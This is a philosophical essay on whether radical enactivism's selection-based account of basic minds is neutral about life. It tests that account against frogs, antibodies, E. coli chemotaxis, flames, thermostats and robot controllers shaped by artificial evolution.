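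Selection partly explains which system has a basic mind. A successful snap involves both a frog and a fly, but selection kept the circuit in frogs because of what it did for frogs. This explains why the snap is directed at the fly and belongs to the frog. However, selection can also favour a gene, a heart or a connection between neurons, so selection alone doesn't explain why the frog has the basic mind rather than the circuit inside it. Autopoietic enactivists can answer that the frog produces and maintains itself, while the circuit doesn't. Hutto and Myin could borrow this answer for animals, but they would then need another one for machines or have to give up neutrality about life.

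### An organism's own norms

Thompson's objection is about where standards of success come from. He says that selection-based theories of function can't account for the autonomy of living things or for biological norms, and that Hutto and Myin ignore the arguments for this. Some of these arguments are against strong adaptationism, the view that selection shapes each trait separately to suit an environment that already exists. In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch proposed natural drift instead. On this view, many ways of living are good enough, and selection doesn't determine which one a lineage follows.

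Enactivists also deny that organisms simply fit themselves to a ready-made environment. They take this point from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, according to the Internet Encyclopedia. Gravity affects all middle-sized animals, but the random jostling of molecules matters more to a microbe. Plant roots release acids that change the soil and help the plant absorb nutrients. What counts as an organism's environment therefore depends partly on the organism.

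Radical enactivists can accept all of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, they don't think selection optimises traits one by one for a neutral, pre-existing world. An etiological function requires only that a trait was kept because of something it did. The trait need not have been the best possible, and the organism may have helped make the environment in which the trait was useful.

The more serious part of Thompson's objection is that selection gives the wrong kind of norm. The swamp frog will starve if it doesn't eat, so flies seem to be good for it from its first minute, although it has no ancestors and has never snapped before. If so, at least one norm comes from the frog's present needs and not from its history. Radical enactivists can allow this and still say that the swamp frog's snap has no target, since what is good for a creature can differ from what it is directed at.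 Vitamin C is good for sailors with scurvy whether or not anything they do is directed at it. But this reply makes it harder to use selection to explain what matters to an organism, and Hutto and Myin suggest that selection does explain this. In a passage that Yaryhina quotes, they say that only an organism's history of interactions determines which aspects of its world are significant to it, at least if the organism can learn.

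### Learning where to aim

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno (2024), in *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality*, accept that basic minds are directed at things without having content, but object that selection doesn't explain how any particular animal comes to be directed at something. They argue that inherited mechanisms have to develop in a suitable environment, just as a person born with an ordinary brain won't develop language if nobody around them speaks. They use the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about a behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism causes it and how it developed in the individual. Radical enactivists and defenders of teleosemantics mainly answer the first two.

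To answer the others, they turn to ecological psychology, which James and Eleanor Gibson founded. Ecological psychologists hold that animals learn to perceive by attending to more useful patterns in the light, sound and other stimulation that already surrounds them. A novice learning to catch a ball might rely on its shadow or sound, which are poor guides to when it will arrive. An expert relies on a variable called tau, the size of the ball's image divided by its rate of growth. If the image is two degrees wide and growing by one degree a second, tau is two seconds, which is roughly how long the ball will take to arrive if its speed stays the same. The expert doesn't have to know the ball's size, speed or distance. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno cite experiments on balancing poles, punching falling balls and intercepting moving objects, in which learners came to rely on more specific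 variables. They conclude that this process establishes the target.

The experiments are good evidence about how people get better at hitting a target, but they don't show how people come to have one, since a novice who misses the ball was already trying to catch it. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno's account also assumes some directedness at the start, because it begins with an organism that has a goal and then describes how the organism finds the information it needs. The account is most useful for describing how a rough inherited response becomes precise, or how a general aim, such as getting food, produces more specific ones.

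Their account also differs less from Hutto and Myin's than it may seem. Hutto and Myin allow that an individual's learning can establish new norms through "an ontogenetic process of selection by consequences", as Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno acknowledge. If a learner keeps using tau because it leads to more catches, this may be selection within a lifetime, of the kind Garson and Dretske describe. The account moves the source of directedness from a creature's ancestors to the creature itself, but it gives no special role to being alive. A robot's camera can also measure how fast a ball's image is growing, and engineers could let feedback decide which variables the robot uses. An ecological psychologist who wanted to exclude the robot would have to say that it has no goal of its own.

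### Could something that isn't alive have interests?

Hutto and Myin face the same difficulty when they say that certain organisms are directed at "situations that can bear on their interests". Froese asks what defines an interest, and how a basic mind could pursue one without any sense of concern. The second question is partly about experience, but the first applies even to creatures that feel nothing.

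The definition that best preserves neutrality would identify interests with whatever past selection favoured. Frogs would have an interest in flies because catching flies helped to preserve the circuit that catches them. A machine with the right selection history would have interests too. But the definition doesn't fit what we ordinarily mean by an interest, because what selection favours can differ from what is good for the individual. Pacific salmon stop eating and swim upriver to spawn, which kills them. Selection favoured the journey because it produced offspring. An animal that learns to press a lever for cocaine also does what past feedback favoured, at the expense of its health.

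Autopoietic enactivists can explain why the cocaine is bad for the animal, since they connect interests with self-maintenance. The salmon is harder for them, because its journey is clearly directed at the spawning ground even though arriving there will not help it survive. If creatures were directed only at what keeps them alive, the journey would have no target. Autopoietic enactivists could answer that a creature must have something at stake to be directed at anything, but that not every target has to serve its survival. This seems plausible, but they would still need something else to explain why the salmon's target is the spawning ground, and selection is an obvious candidate. The two theories might then be complementary, with self-maintenance explaining why things can go well or badly for a creature and selection explaining what its responses are directed at. Radical enactivists who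 accepted this combination would no longer be neutral about life, or at least about the self-maintaining organisation of living things.

Hutto and Myin could instead stop talking about interests. Interests do not appear in the argument for neutrality, and a snap can fail to do what earlier snaps did without anybody being worse off. This would suit their general approach of removing whatever enactivism can do without. But they also hope to explain most animal activity as "motivated" as well as skilful, and it is hard to see what would motivate a creature for which nothing is better or worse.

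Things can go well or badly for the swamp frog, but it has no selection history. The robot trained to collect soda cans has the opposite problem. If training gave its movements a target, the robot fails when it leaves a can on the floor, but only its owners are worse off. Radical enactivists who think the robot could have a basic mind must hold that this kind of failure is enough for directedness. Otherwise, they need an account of interests, and the one other enactivists offer starts from a thing that has to keep itself in existence.

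## How little can count as a basic mind

A diseased heart that can't pump blood also fails by a standard that selection set, but nobody thinks hearts have minds. Radical enactivists can explain that a heart has a function but doesn't pick out one kind of thing in its surroundings and respond to it, as a frog does with flies. Antibodies are harder to rule out because they do have specific targets.

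An antibody is a protein that attaches to molecules of a particular shape, such as part of the surface of a bacterium. The body makes white blood cells that carry antibodies of many shapes, which vary largely at random. During an infection, the cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply. Their descendants vary again, and those with a better fit multiply most. Somebody who recovers therefore has antibodies that exist because earlier antibodies of the same kind attached to that invader. On Millikan's and Garson's definitions, attaching to it is their function. Antibodies can also go wrong in the way a frog does when it snaps at a pellet. In rheumatic fever, antibodies produced against streptococcal bacteria also attach to tissue in the patient's heart.

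The argument that radical enactivism is neutral about life depends on two assumptions, that the right selection history gives a response ur-intentionality and that anything with such responses has a basic mind. Together, they imply that antibodies have basic minds. Radical enactivists could accept this, but then "mind" would mean little more than "thing with a selected response to a specific target". If they reject it, they have to treat selection history as only one condition for a basic mind and say what the others are.

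### Who is too generous?

The liberality objection is that a theory attributes minds to too many things. Hutto and Myin raise it against autopoietic enactivists, who hold that every living thing makes sense of its world. Kee (2018) reports in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism* that Hutto and Myin reject any suggestion that basic responses "create, carry, and consume meanings". On their view, a bacterium responds to sugar without the sugar meaning anything to it.

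Some autopoietic enactivists have seen mind-like features in very simple systems. *The Embodied Mind* describes Bittorio, a simulation made of simple cells that switch between 1 and 0 according to fixed rules. When Varela, Thompson and Rosch surrounded Bittorio with random 1s and 0s, its patterns changed depending on what it met. They called this a minimal kind of interpretation, but admitted that it was very different from interpretation that depends on experience. Varela, Thompson and others later turned to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who found traces of subjectivity, freedom and mortality even in a bacterium. Kee points out that this goes well beyond Maurice Merleau-Ponty, another of their main sources, whose examples of behaviour all come from animals with central nervous systems.

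De Jesus (2016), in *Autopoietic enactivism, phenomenology and the deep continuity between life and mind*, tries to answer the objection on behalf of autopoietic enactivists but finds reasons to think it is justified. De Jesus traces the problem to phenomenology, which begins with human experience, so a theory that uses its concepts to describe bacteria is likely to make them seem too much like people. De Jesus thinks this fits badly with the claim that mind is continuous with life throughout nature, and warns that the theory will remain unstable unless its defenders reconsider what phenomenology contributes to it.

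Kee thinks the criticism of phenomenology is mostly misdirected, but agrees that the use of Jonas caused confusion. Kee proposes reserving sense-making, in the phenomenological sense, for sentient creatures. Giovanna Colombetti, whom Kee quotes, offers a milder correction, saying that the theory implies only that every living thing has a point of view from which the world acquires meaning, not that every living thing is conscious. This removes the most extravagant interpretation, but a point of view without consciousness still needs explaining. But Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, still argues that all living systems are cognitive in a basic sense.

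The objection is also awkward for Hutto and Myin, who can't easily accuse their rivals of drawing the boundary too loosely if their own theory puts bacteria and apes in one category. If Schlicht and Starzak are right that radical enactivists accept cognition in single cells, the two camps agree that a bacterium has some kind of mind and disagree about how to describe it. Kee adds that Hutto and Myin's category of basic minds covers a vast range of abilities and experiences, which they then have to explain with sparse concepts.

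### Rust, convection and flames

In *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, Abramova and Villalobos (2015) direct the liberality objection at ur-intentionality itself. They reply to Hutto and Satne, who described ur-intentionality as responding to some things and not others, and as being directed at what one responds to. Abramova and Villalobos argue that selective responding is too common to distinguish minds from other things, and that the directedness is only apparent.

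Everything interacts with some things and not others. Water mixes with wine but not with oil, and nobody thinks that water is directed at wine. An enactivist might answer that water turns into something else when it mixes, whereas a bacterium remains a bacterium after it responds to sugar. But an iron bowl left in damp air reacts selectively with water and oxygen, and it is still a bowl when it has rusted. The bowl therefore also fits Maturana's definition of adaptation as keeping the same organisation through changes of structure.

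The bowl is passive, so the enactivist might require a system to do something to keep itself going. Abramova and Villalobos respond with dissipative structures, patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through them. Heating a shallow layer of liquid from below makes warm liquid rise and cooler liquid sink, and the movement can organise itself into regular convection cells. These survive small disturbances but disappear if the heating becomes too strong. The enactivist might object that the heat comes from outside, but flames are dissipative structures that sustain themselves, as living things are. Abramova and Villalobos conclude that defenders of ur-intentionality must either attribute it to candle flames and stars or give a principled reason for starting with organisms.

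### Goals as appearances

Abramova and Villalobos use the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's work on stability to answer the possible objection that organisms pursue goals and flames don't. A pendulum returns to the centre whichever way somebody pushes it. Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre, because it responds differently to different pushes but always ends up in the same place. We now explain this by gravity, and Abramova and Villalobos think an animal's goals seem more real only because its stability is more complex.

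Abramova and Villalobos move from simple mechanisms to animals in stages. A thermostat, unlike a pendulum, has a feedback mechanism that counteracts disturbances. It stabilises one variable, whereas an animal stabilises many, including temperature, blood pressure and glucose. These variables affect one another, so correcting one can upset another. Animals also have second-order feedback. If an animal is in pain, a mechanism that monitors its condition keeps changing how its senses and muscles work together until some behaviour brings the stimulation back within bounds. Finally, a thermostat without power can be switched on again later, but an animal cut off from matter and energy for too long falls apart. When a thirsty animal walks to the kitchen and drinks, we see a purpose, but Abramova and Villalobos see only many interacting mechanisms returning to their stable ranges.

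They also deny that an animal's senses and movements are directed at the world. What reaches a frog's eye affects how the frog moves, and its movement affects what reaches its eye next, in a loop that passes through the frog's nerves and its surroundings. Maturana argued that we think of the loop as directed at the outside world because we observe it from there. If we could stand in the gap between two neurons, we would think the rest of the loop was directed at that gap.

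Abramova and Villalobos compare goals to the apparent movement of the Sun around the Earth. We can explain why the Sun seems to move, but we can't use its movement to explain the length of a day. But the comparison assumes what they need to prove. The Sun's apparent orbit is an illusion because it is incompatible with what actually happens, and complex stability isn't obviously incompatible with having a goal. At least in simple creatures, having a goal might consist in such stability, just as digestion consists of chemical reactions and is still real.

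Abramova and Villalobos's account of living things also weakens their first argument. They say that organisms seem to be the only systems in nature that combine many interacting second-order mechanisms with dependence on a constant flow of matter and energy. An enactivist could use this principled difference between an organism and a flame to decide where ur-intentionality begins. Abramova and Villalobos would answer that the difference only explains why organisms look directed. But that reply depends on their claim that directedness is only an appearance, and without that claim the flame example adds little to their case.

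In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Dave Ward had already criticised enactivists' use of purpose. They later argued that the enactivists' use of Jonas is anthropomorphic and proposed an alternative based on Maturana. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, a commentary on that later work, replies that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same charge.

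### The reply from selection

Radical enactivists can reply more directly that the bowl, the convection cells and the flame were not selected for their responses. The bowl rusts because iron reacts with oxygen and water, not because earlier bowls benefited from rusting. One flame can light another, but the new flame's size and heat depend on its own fuel and air, so flames have descendants without inheriting useful differences. Frogs, by contrast, snap at flies because snapping fed their ancestors. Hutto and Satne appealed to this kind of history. Abramova and Villalobos describe that appeal accurately, but their own examples concern only present behaviour.

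They suggest an answer by following Maturana in comparing a living thing to a boat drifting without oars or rudder, whose course depends at each moment on the wind and waves. They say that the history of a species is a similar drift, and that only an observer sees selection in it. Evolution has no destination, but etiological functions don't need one. The snaps of earlier frogs can explain why frogs have their visual system, whether or not anyone observes them.

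Selection doesn't easily answer Maturana's point about the loop. Ancestral frogs ate only if a fly was in front of them and chemical signals crossed the gaps between their neurons. Because past success depended on both, selection alone doesn't explain why the frog is directed at the fly rather than the gap. The natural answer is that the frog makes and maintains the gap as part of itself, while the fly exists independently. That seems right, but it relies on a distinction between an individual and its surroundings that Hutto and Myin's theory has trouble drawing.

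The reply doesn't exclude all machines either. Ashby built a device called the Homeostat to show that second-order feedback works without life. When its readings went out of range, it kept changing its settings until the readings came back into range. If keeping whatever works counts as selection, as it may on Garson's view of trial and error, the Homeostat's final settings have a selection history. The Homeostat would then meet the condition that excludes flames, as an antibody does, but few people would say that either has a mind.

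### How a bacterium finds sugar

Researchers who ask how little can count as cognition often use the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards some chemicals and away from others. This behaviour is called chemotaxis, and *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006) describes how it works. The bacterium has about six thin propellers called flagella. They push it forward in a run of up to a few seconds when they turn anticlockwise, and make it tumble for about a tenth of a second when they turn clockwise. Each tumble changes its direction by 60 degrees on average.

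*E. coli* is too small to compare the concentration of sugar at its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past. It does this with two chemical pathways that work at different speeds:

1. The fast pathway works within milliseconds. When attractive molecules occupy the bacterium's receptors, the level of a protein that triggers tumbling falls, so the bacterium runs for longer.
2. The slow pathway takes seconds or minutes. It adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors and removes them again, which gradually resets the receptors.

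The number of tags reflects how much of the attractant was present a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the fast pathway stays ahead of the slow one and the bacterium tumbles less. If the bacterium enters water that is equally sweet everywhere, it tumbles less at first and then returns to its usual rate. It therefore responds to changes in concentration, not to the absolute amount. Runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, so on average the bacterium gets closer without ever steering.

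The system that guides *E. coli* towards nutrients has a selection history, and its behaviour can miss its target, since the bacterium also swims towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients but that it can't use. What else would a basic mind need?

### Four conditions to add

Van Duijn and colleagues propose sensorimotor coordination as the minimum requirement. A system has it when what it senses guides how it moves, and its movement changes what it senses next. They contrast chemotaxis with another response in the same bacterium. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, *E. coli* switches on genes that let it digest lactose. This response is selective and useful, but it only alters the bacterium's own chemistry, whereas chemotaxis changes where the bacterium is and therefore which molecules will be available to its metabolism. The contrast helps exclude antibodies, which, like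 the lactose response, respond only to whatever reaches them. It also helps exclude hearts, which move blood but don't use movement to explore anything.

Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators had argued that cognition needs a nervous system, because only a nervous system allows sensing and movement to work independently of metabolism. They regarded bacterial swimming as an extension of metabolism. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that the two pathways in *E. coli* depend on metabolism for energy but have their own organisation. The pathways connect sensing to movement and hold a brief memory, much as a nervous system does. This reply is convincing because Moreno required a nervous system for what it does, and something simpler can do a version of the same job.

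But requiring sensorimotor coordination still lets in some surprising cases. Certain white blood cells crawl after bacteria by following the chemicals that the bacteria release, so they coordinate sensing and movement much as *E. coli* does. Because they are living cells, they also meet van Duijn and colleagues' requirement that the sensorimotor mechanism belong to a self-producing system. By that standard, each of these cells would have a basic mind, and a person would contain billions of them.

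Hutto's condition would exclude these cells. Abramova and Villalobos report that in 2008 he described intentionality as "an attitude of the whole organism expressed in their behaviour", and not a property of its inner states. The white blood cell, the heart and the antibody are parts of an organism, whereas *E. coli* is a complete one. This is the simplest solution to the antibody problem, but it isn't always clear when a response belongs to the whole organism. A frog whose spinal cord has been severed from its brain will still wipe an irritant off its skin with its hind leg. The wiping is well aimed, selected and useful to the whole frog, although much of the frog takes no part in it. A radical enactivist could say that the response belongs to the frog because selection favoured it for what it did for frogs. But selection also favoured antibodies for what they did for their owners, so the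 condition has to concern how the response works as well as whom it benefits.

Flexibility is another candidate. Hutto and Myin say that living things are "set up to be set off" by certain features of the world. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, object that this makes behaviour sound too rigid. Desert ants wander in search of food and then return to the nest in a straight line, though the nest is out of sight and can't be triggering their return. Hutto and Myin answer the general worry about rigidity by citing the philosopher Fermin Fulda's work on bacteria. Fulda argues that a creature can be more than an automaton without being capable of thought. On Fulda's account, an agent is a whole system that can respond appropriately to the opportunities its surroundings offer, and agency comes in degrees.

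*E. coli* can reach sugar from any starting point, but a pendulum can also reach its centre from any starting point. To exclude the pendulum, flexibility should involve changing method when one method fails. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, does this by switching between several ways of avoiding a persistent irritant. In chemotaxis *E. coli* only changes how often it tumbles, so it meets this condition weakly at best. Fulda concludes that bacteria are adaptive agents but not cognitive, because they lack an open-ended ability to respond to reasons. Hutto and Myin don't think basic cognition involves reasons, so they can adopt Fulda's account of agency without this restriction, but they can't cite Fulda in support of bacterial minds.

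The most demanding condition is learning, meaning that a system's experience changes how it responds later. The tags on *E. coli*'s receptors record the recent past, but the record disappears within minutes and leaves the bacterium responding as it did before. The tags also change regardless of whether swimming has led to food, so the bacterium isn't learning what works. Learning seems too strict a condition for having any basic mind, although Dretske had a good reason for valuing it, since it can give an individual's responses targets of their own. If every response had to be learned, a newly mature frog's first snap at a fly would have no target. A more plausible condition is only that the creature can learn something, which frogs are able to do.

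### Six cases

Plants complicate these conditions because most respond by growing. Van Duijn and colleagues want a theory that separates the rabbit's cognition from the carrot's, and they criticise equating life with cognition because it does not do this. But a shoot that bends towards a window changes its own position, and a Venus flytrap closes fast enough to catch an insect. In the table, "sensorimotor coordination" means only the link between sensing and acting, and does not require the system to be alive.

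| Case | Selection history | Sensorimotor coordination | Flexible agency | Learning | Response by the whole organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Yes | No | No | No | No, it is a part |
| Flame | No | No | No | No | No, it is not an organism |
| Thermostat | Only through its designers' choices | Minimal, since it senses and changes temperature | No | No | No, it is not an organism |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Weak in chemotaxis | Not in chemotaxis | Yes |
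| Plant | Yes | Clear in a flytrap, doubtful in slow growth | Some, since growth adjusts to conditions | Disputed | Sometimes, though one shoot may respond alone |
| Frog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its snap is inherited | Yes |

If a basic mind requires both a selection history and sensorimotor coordination, then hearts, antibodies and flames don't have one, bacteria and frogs do, and some plants are doubtful cases. White blood cells also qualify unless we require that the response belong to a whole system rather than a part of one. Even with that requirement, a thermostat might qualify if its designers' choices count as selection, and we would need to require some flexibility or learning to exclude it. None of these conditions explicitly requires life, as long as we say "whole system" instead of "whole organism", so we would have to investigate whether a machine meets them.

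Other combinations of conditions decide in advance whether a machine can have a basic mind. If an organism is by definition alive, requiring a response by the whole organism excludes every non-living machine, whatever its behaviour or history. Van Duijn and colleagues' full condition excludes any machine that doesn't produce and maintain itself, though it would admit one that did. Hutto and Myin describe the space between automata and thinkers as one for "living, adaptive agents", which excludes machines if we take "living" literally. These restrictions could be correct, but the heart and antibody problem doesn't support them. Hearts and antibodies are products of living things, and requiring a whole system is enough to exclude both. Anybody who wants to add life to the definition needs a separate argument, such as the autopoietic enactivists' argument from precariousness.

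## Robots shaped by artificial evolution

Engineers have been evolving robot controllers since the early 1990s, and of all machines these have the history most like a frog's. A controller turns signals from a robot's sensors into commands for its motors, and it is often a small neural network. Instead of setting the network's weights by hand, engineers can use an evolutionary algorithm, which works roughly as follows:

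1. The engineers choose a way to describe a controller by a string of numbers or symbols.
2. A computer generates a population of strings, usually at random.
3. It builds a controller from each string and lets the controller run the robot for a few trials.
4. A scoring rule turns what the robot did into a number.
5. The computer copies the strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be copied, and makes small random changes to the copies. Some algorithms also combine parts of two strings.
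6. The new strings replace the old ones, and the computer repeats steps 3 to 5 for many generations.

In artificial evolution, engineers have to define what counts as good performance but don't need to know how to achieve it. For two classic experiments from the 1990s, researchers later worked out what the evolved controllers were responding to.

### Circles and diamonds

Randall Beer simulated an agent to study the simplest behaviour that might count as cognitive. The agent slides left and right along the floor of a flat world while an object falls towards it, and its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents following Beer's specification to find out how they performed the task.

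The world measures 400 units by 275, and the agent is a disc 30 units across. Seven sensors point upwards in a fan, and each measures the distance to the object along one line. They feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons, one for each direction. The activity y of each neuron changes according to the equation

τ dy/dt = −y + Σ w σ(g(y′ + θ)) + I

Here y′ is the activity of a neuron that sends signals to the one being modelled, w is the strength of that connection, and g and θ set how readily the sending neuron responds. The function σ keeps each signal between 0 and 1, I is any input from a sensor, and τ determines how slowly the neuron reacts. Evolution sets the constants. Fitzpatrick used a population of 100, and a fully competent agent appeared after several thousand generations.

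This agent first moves towards the object, whatever its shape, and then either stays with it or moves away. Fitzpatrick's tests indicate that this choice depends on the object's width, although Beer had suggested that such agents might distinguish smooth things from pointed ones. A circle with a diameter of 30 is 30 units wide, whereas a diamond with sides of 30 is about 42.4 units from corner to corner. When Fitzpatrick dropped a circle 42.4 units wide, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it. The agent relied mostly on two of its seven sensors. The periods in which these two detected the object overlapped when the agent passed under a diamond, but were separated by a gap when it passed under a circle. By artificially changing the length of the gap, Fitzpatrick could shift the agent from full attraction to full avoidance.

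Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for this task relied on width. This doesn't prove that Beer's own agents did, but it shows that the specification allowed it. Beer later published a detailed mathematical analysis of one of his agents. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark praises this analysis as an example of the understanding that such methods can offer, even for behaviour that seems to call for a more traditional breakdown into subproblems. Radical enactivists would welcome this kind of explanation because it describes the agent and its surroundings as one changing system.

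If selection gave Fitzpatrick's agent a target, it could have been circles or narrow things, because every narrow object during the agent's evolution was a circle. Fodor raised the same problem about the frog. Neander's approach, which starts from what the sensors respond to, favours narrow things. Millikan's favours circles, because approaching circles led to copying, while width only helped the agent to approach them. On her approach, an agent that avoids a wide circle has failed.

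But the case that circles are the agent's targets is weaker than the case that flies are the frog's. A fly feeds a frog because of what the fly is made of, whereas being near a circle helped the agent only because the scoring rule rewarded it. The agent's history shows that ordinary diamonds are not targets, but it doesn't settle whether wide circles are, because nobody applied the rule to them during the agent's evolution.

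### The triangle on the wall

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers for a physical robot at the University of Sussex, partly because realistic vision was hard to simulate. The robot, a cylinder about 150 millimetres across, hung from a gantry, an overhead frame that moved it as if it had two wheels. Its camera looked into a tilted mirror. The controller received only the brightness of three circular patches in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 15. Part of each genetic string specified the size and position of the patches and the rest specified the controller's network, so the patches and the network evolved together.

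The population was only 30, and each generation took about an hour and a half to test. The best string was twice as likely to breed as the middle one, and the computer kept an unchanged copy of it. Harvey and colleagues made the task harder in stages. The robot first had to approach a wide white strip along one wall, then a piece of white paper 22 centimetres wide. Finally, they put up a white rectangle and a white triangle, each 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 centimetres high. The computer checked the robot's position 20 times in each trial. The robot scored more the closer it was to the triangle, with triple points inside a certain distance. It lost points for coming that close to the rectangle.

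After about 15 more generations, the best controllers approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. Harvey and colleagues analysed one that used only two of its three patches. The robot turned on the spot when both patches were dark, drove straight ahead when only the second was bright, and turned again when the first became bright. It often lined up with an edge of the rectangle, but as it got closer both patches became bright and it swung round towards the triangle. When both patches became bright near the triangle, a slight turn was enough to darken the first again, and the robot continued forwards. So the controller responded to light and dark in two small areas, and their layout suited the triangle's shape.

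The computer calculated the score from the robot's distance to the place where the triangle hung, so the triangle itself may not have been the robot's target. If the triangle had been taken down, the robot would have scored just as well for reaching that place, although it would have had trouble finding it. Harvey and colleagues describe no trials in which the triangle and the rectangle swapped places.

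The triangle may therefore have been a landmark. Niko Tinbergen put a ring of pine cones around the entrance to a digger wasp's nest, then moved the ring while she was away. She flew back to the middle of the ring, although her target was the nest. Similarly, the robot's target may have been a place on the wall. Beer's task avoids this problem because the objects fall in different places, so an agent can do well only by following the object itself. Harvey and colleagues could have avoided it by moving the triangle between trials. If selection determines targets, small decisions about how to run an experiment can change what the resulting machine is directed at.

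Some earlier controllers from the same project failed more clearly. They had evolved to approach the narrow strip of paper, but had come to rely on other bright features of the arena. When Harvey and colleagues started them in new positions or moved the target, they tended to chase spots of reflected light. Controllers that responded to such features had been copied only because doing so led the robot to the paper. A robot that chased reflected light therefore failed by the standard of its selection history, just as a frog does when it snaps at a pellet.

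### Testing the history

These experiments probably satisfy the conditions on selection more literally than any other machine's history does. The strings varied, and the computer copied some more than others because of what the controllers had done. The 30 strings at Sussex also competed for a fixed number of places in the next generation, and each string's chance depended on its rank among the others. This seems to meet even Garson's requirement that members of a population affect one another through common resources. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network, so it is much less clear that anything is copied.

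Like a new mutation, a random string in the first generation has no function, but its descendants can have one. At Sussex, two runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations, so Harvey and colleagues watched a random population and picked out a controller that moved forwards and changed its behaviour when the white target came into view. They filled the next population with copies of it. Two runs that began this way produced very good controllers in fewer than 10 generations. Harvey and colleagues call their approach "human-directed evolution", which is open to the obvious objection that people did some of the selecting.

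### Whose purpose?

Harvey and colleagues wanted a robot that approached triangles and wrote a rule that rewarded this behaviour. Perhaps approaching the triangle was therefore only their purpose rather than the robot's, just as telling the time is a watchmaker's purpose for a watch.

But people have also bred dogs for their own purposes. Pointers freeze and aim their noses at hidden birds because hunters bred the dogs that did this well. The hunters' wishes explain why those dogs had more puppies, but the dog itself is directed at the bird. Animals' preferences can also drive selection. Peacocks have long trains partly because peahens mated with males that had them, yet attracting peahens is a function of the train, not of the peahen. For an etiological function, it doesn't matter whether an effect led to copying because it produced food, pleased a mate or satisfied a person.

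The experiments show that selection can favour something other than what people want. Fitzpatrick's agents distinguished widths, although the task was meant to be about shapes. At Sussex, a software error had switched off the robot's touch sensors and turned one of their input units into a source of random noise. In one of the best controllers, this noise helped to drive the circuit that turned the robot on the spot when it couldn't see the target. Nobody had intended this or even known that the unit was noisy. Its connections could therefore have the function of feeding noise into the circuit, which can't have been a purpose of the experimenters.

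The comparison with dogs is limited because breeders started with wolves, which already hunted and had minds, whereas the Sussex controllers began as random strings. So dogs show that selection by people can change the target of a response, but not that it can create a target where there was none. Still, radical enactivists believe that natural selection produced the first directed responses from undirected ones, and they would need to explain why selection couldn't do the same when people are involved. Somebody having wanted the result doesn't seem to be a sufficient reason.

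### A history inside a computer

Fitzpatrick's agents encountered only simulated circles. The computer stored an object's shape and position as numbers, then calculated what each sensor would detect and where the agent would go. Just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, simulated evolution may not select anything.

But only the agent's world was simulated. The computer stored 100 strings and copied some of them because of how their networks performed, so those strings have a real selection history. The difficulty is that there was never a round object for the agent's response to target. The only real things the networks dealt with were patterns in the computer's memory. A radical enactivist could say that these patterns were the agent's surroundings and that its response was directed at one of them, which is odd but consistent with the theory.

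It would also mean that moving a controller from a simulation to a physical robot could leave its responses without suitable targets. If engineers built a robot around one of these networks and dropped real discs towards it, the robot might catch them perfectly straight away, even though real discs had played no part in the network's selection. This problem doesn't arise for the Sussex robot. A computer ran its neural network, but the paper, the light, the robot's movements and its failure when it chased a reflection were all physical.

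### Nothing at stake

The dog comparison is less useful for answering the objection that nothing matters to an evolved robot. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) regard such robots as useful models but deny that the robots' goals are their own. They use Hans Jonas's example of a torpedo that detects a ship and steers towards it. The torpedo has sensing, movement and feedback between them, but it remains the same torpedo whether or not it is running. It therefore lacks the precariousness that autopoietic enactivists regard as the source of an organism's concerns. Froese and Ziemke add that evolving the feedback instead of designing it makes no difference, because the scoring rule still imposes a goal from outside.

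Froese and Ziemke use the example of a robot, imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that must keep moving around a table without falling off. They suppose that an experimenter adds a rule that it must also stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle now counts as failure, but this matters only to the experimenter. The argument is convincing as long as the rule exists only in the experimenter's notes. If the computer also used the rule to choose which controllers to copy for 50 generations, the robots might well come to stay on one side, and the rule would help to explain why. The example therefore shows that a rule doesn't give a robot a norm just because somebody applies it, but it leaves open whether selection by the rule could do so.

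Froese and Ziemke would not accept that reply, because they don't think natural selection gives animals their own goals either. In their view, the success of an animal's ancestors can't explain what makes a goal the animal's own. This weakens their objection as a case against evolved robots in particular, because a radical enactivist who accepted it would also lose the explanation of the frog's snap. They add that if we explained our own actions by our ancestors' success, we would have no genuine reasons left for believing the explanation. But the history of our ability to reason doesn't show that our reasons are bad, and Hutto and Myin don't think that basic minds act for reasons anyway.

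Some evolved robots have something like an internal condition to protect. Ezequiel Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of each neuron within a certain range. If a neuron left the range, its incoming connections changed until it returned. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots drove away from the lights. This pushed their neurons out of range, so the connections began to change. Some of the robots eventually approached the lights again, although their ancestors had never experienced such a swap. Unlike the fixed Sussex networks, these robots could adjust when something went wrong, so they come closer to the flexibility and learning that a stricter definition of a basic mind might require.

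Froese and Ziemke reply that the range was still imposed from outside. The neurons might also settle back into range while the robot kept avoiding the lights, because the neurons' stability and the robot's behaviour are linked only by the way the robot happened to evolve. By contrast, a bacterium that fails to find food eventually loses the mechanism it uses to look for it.

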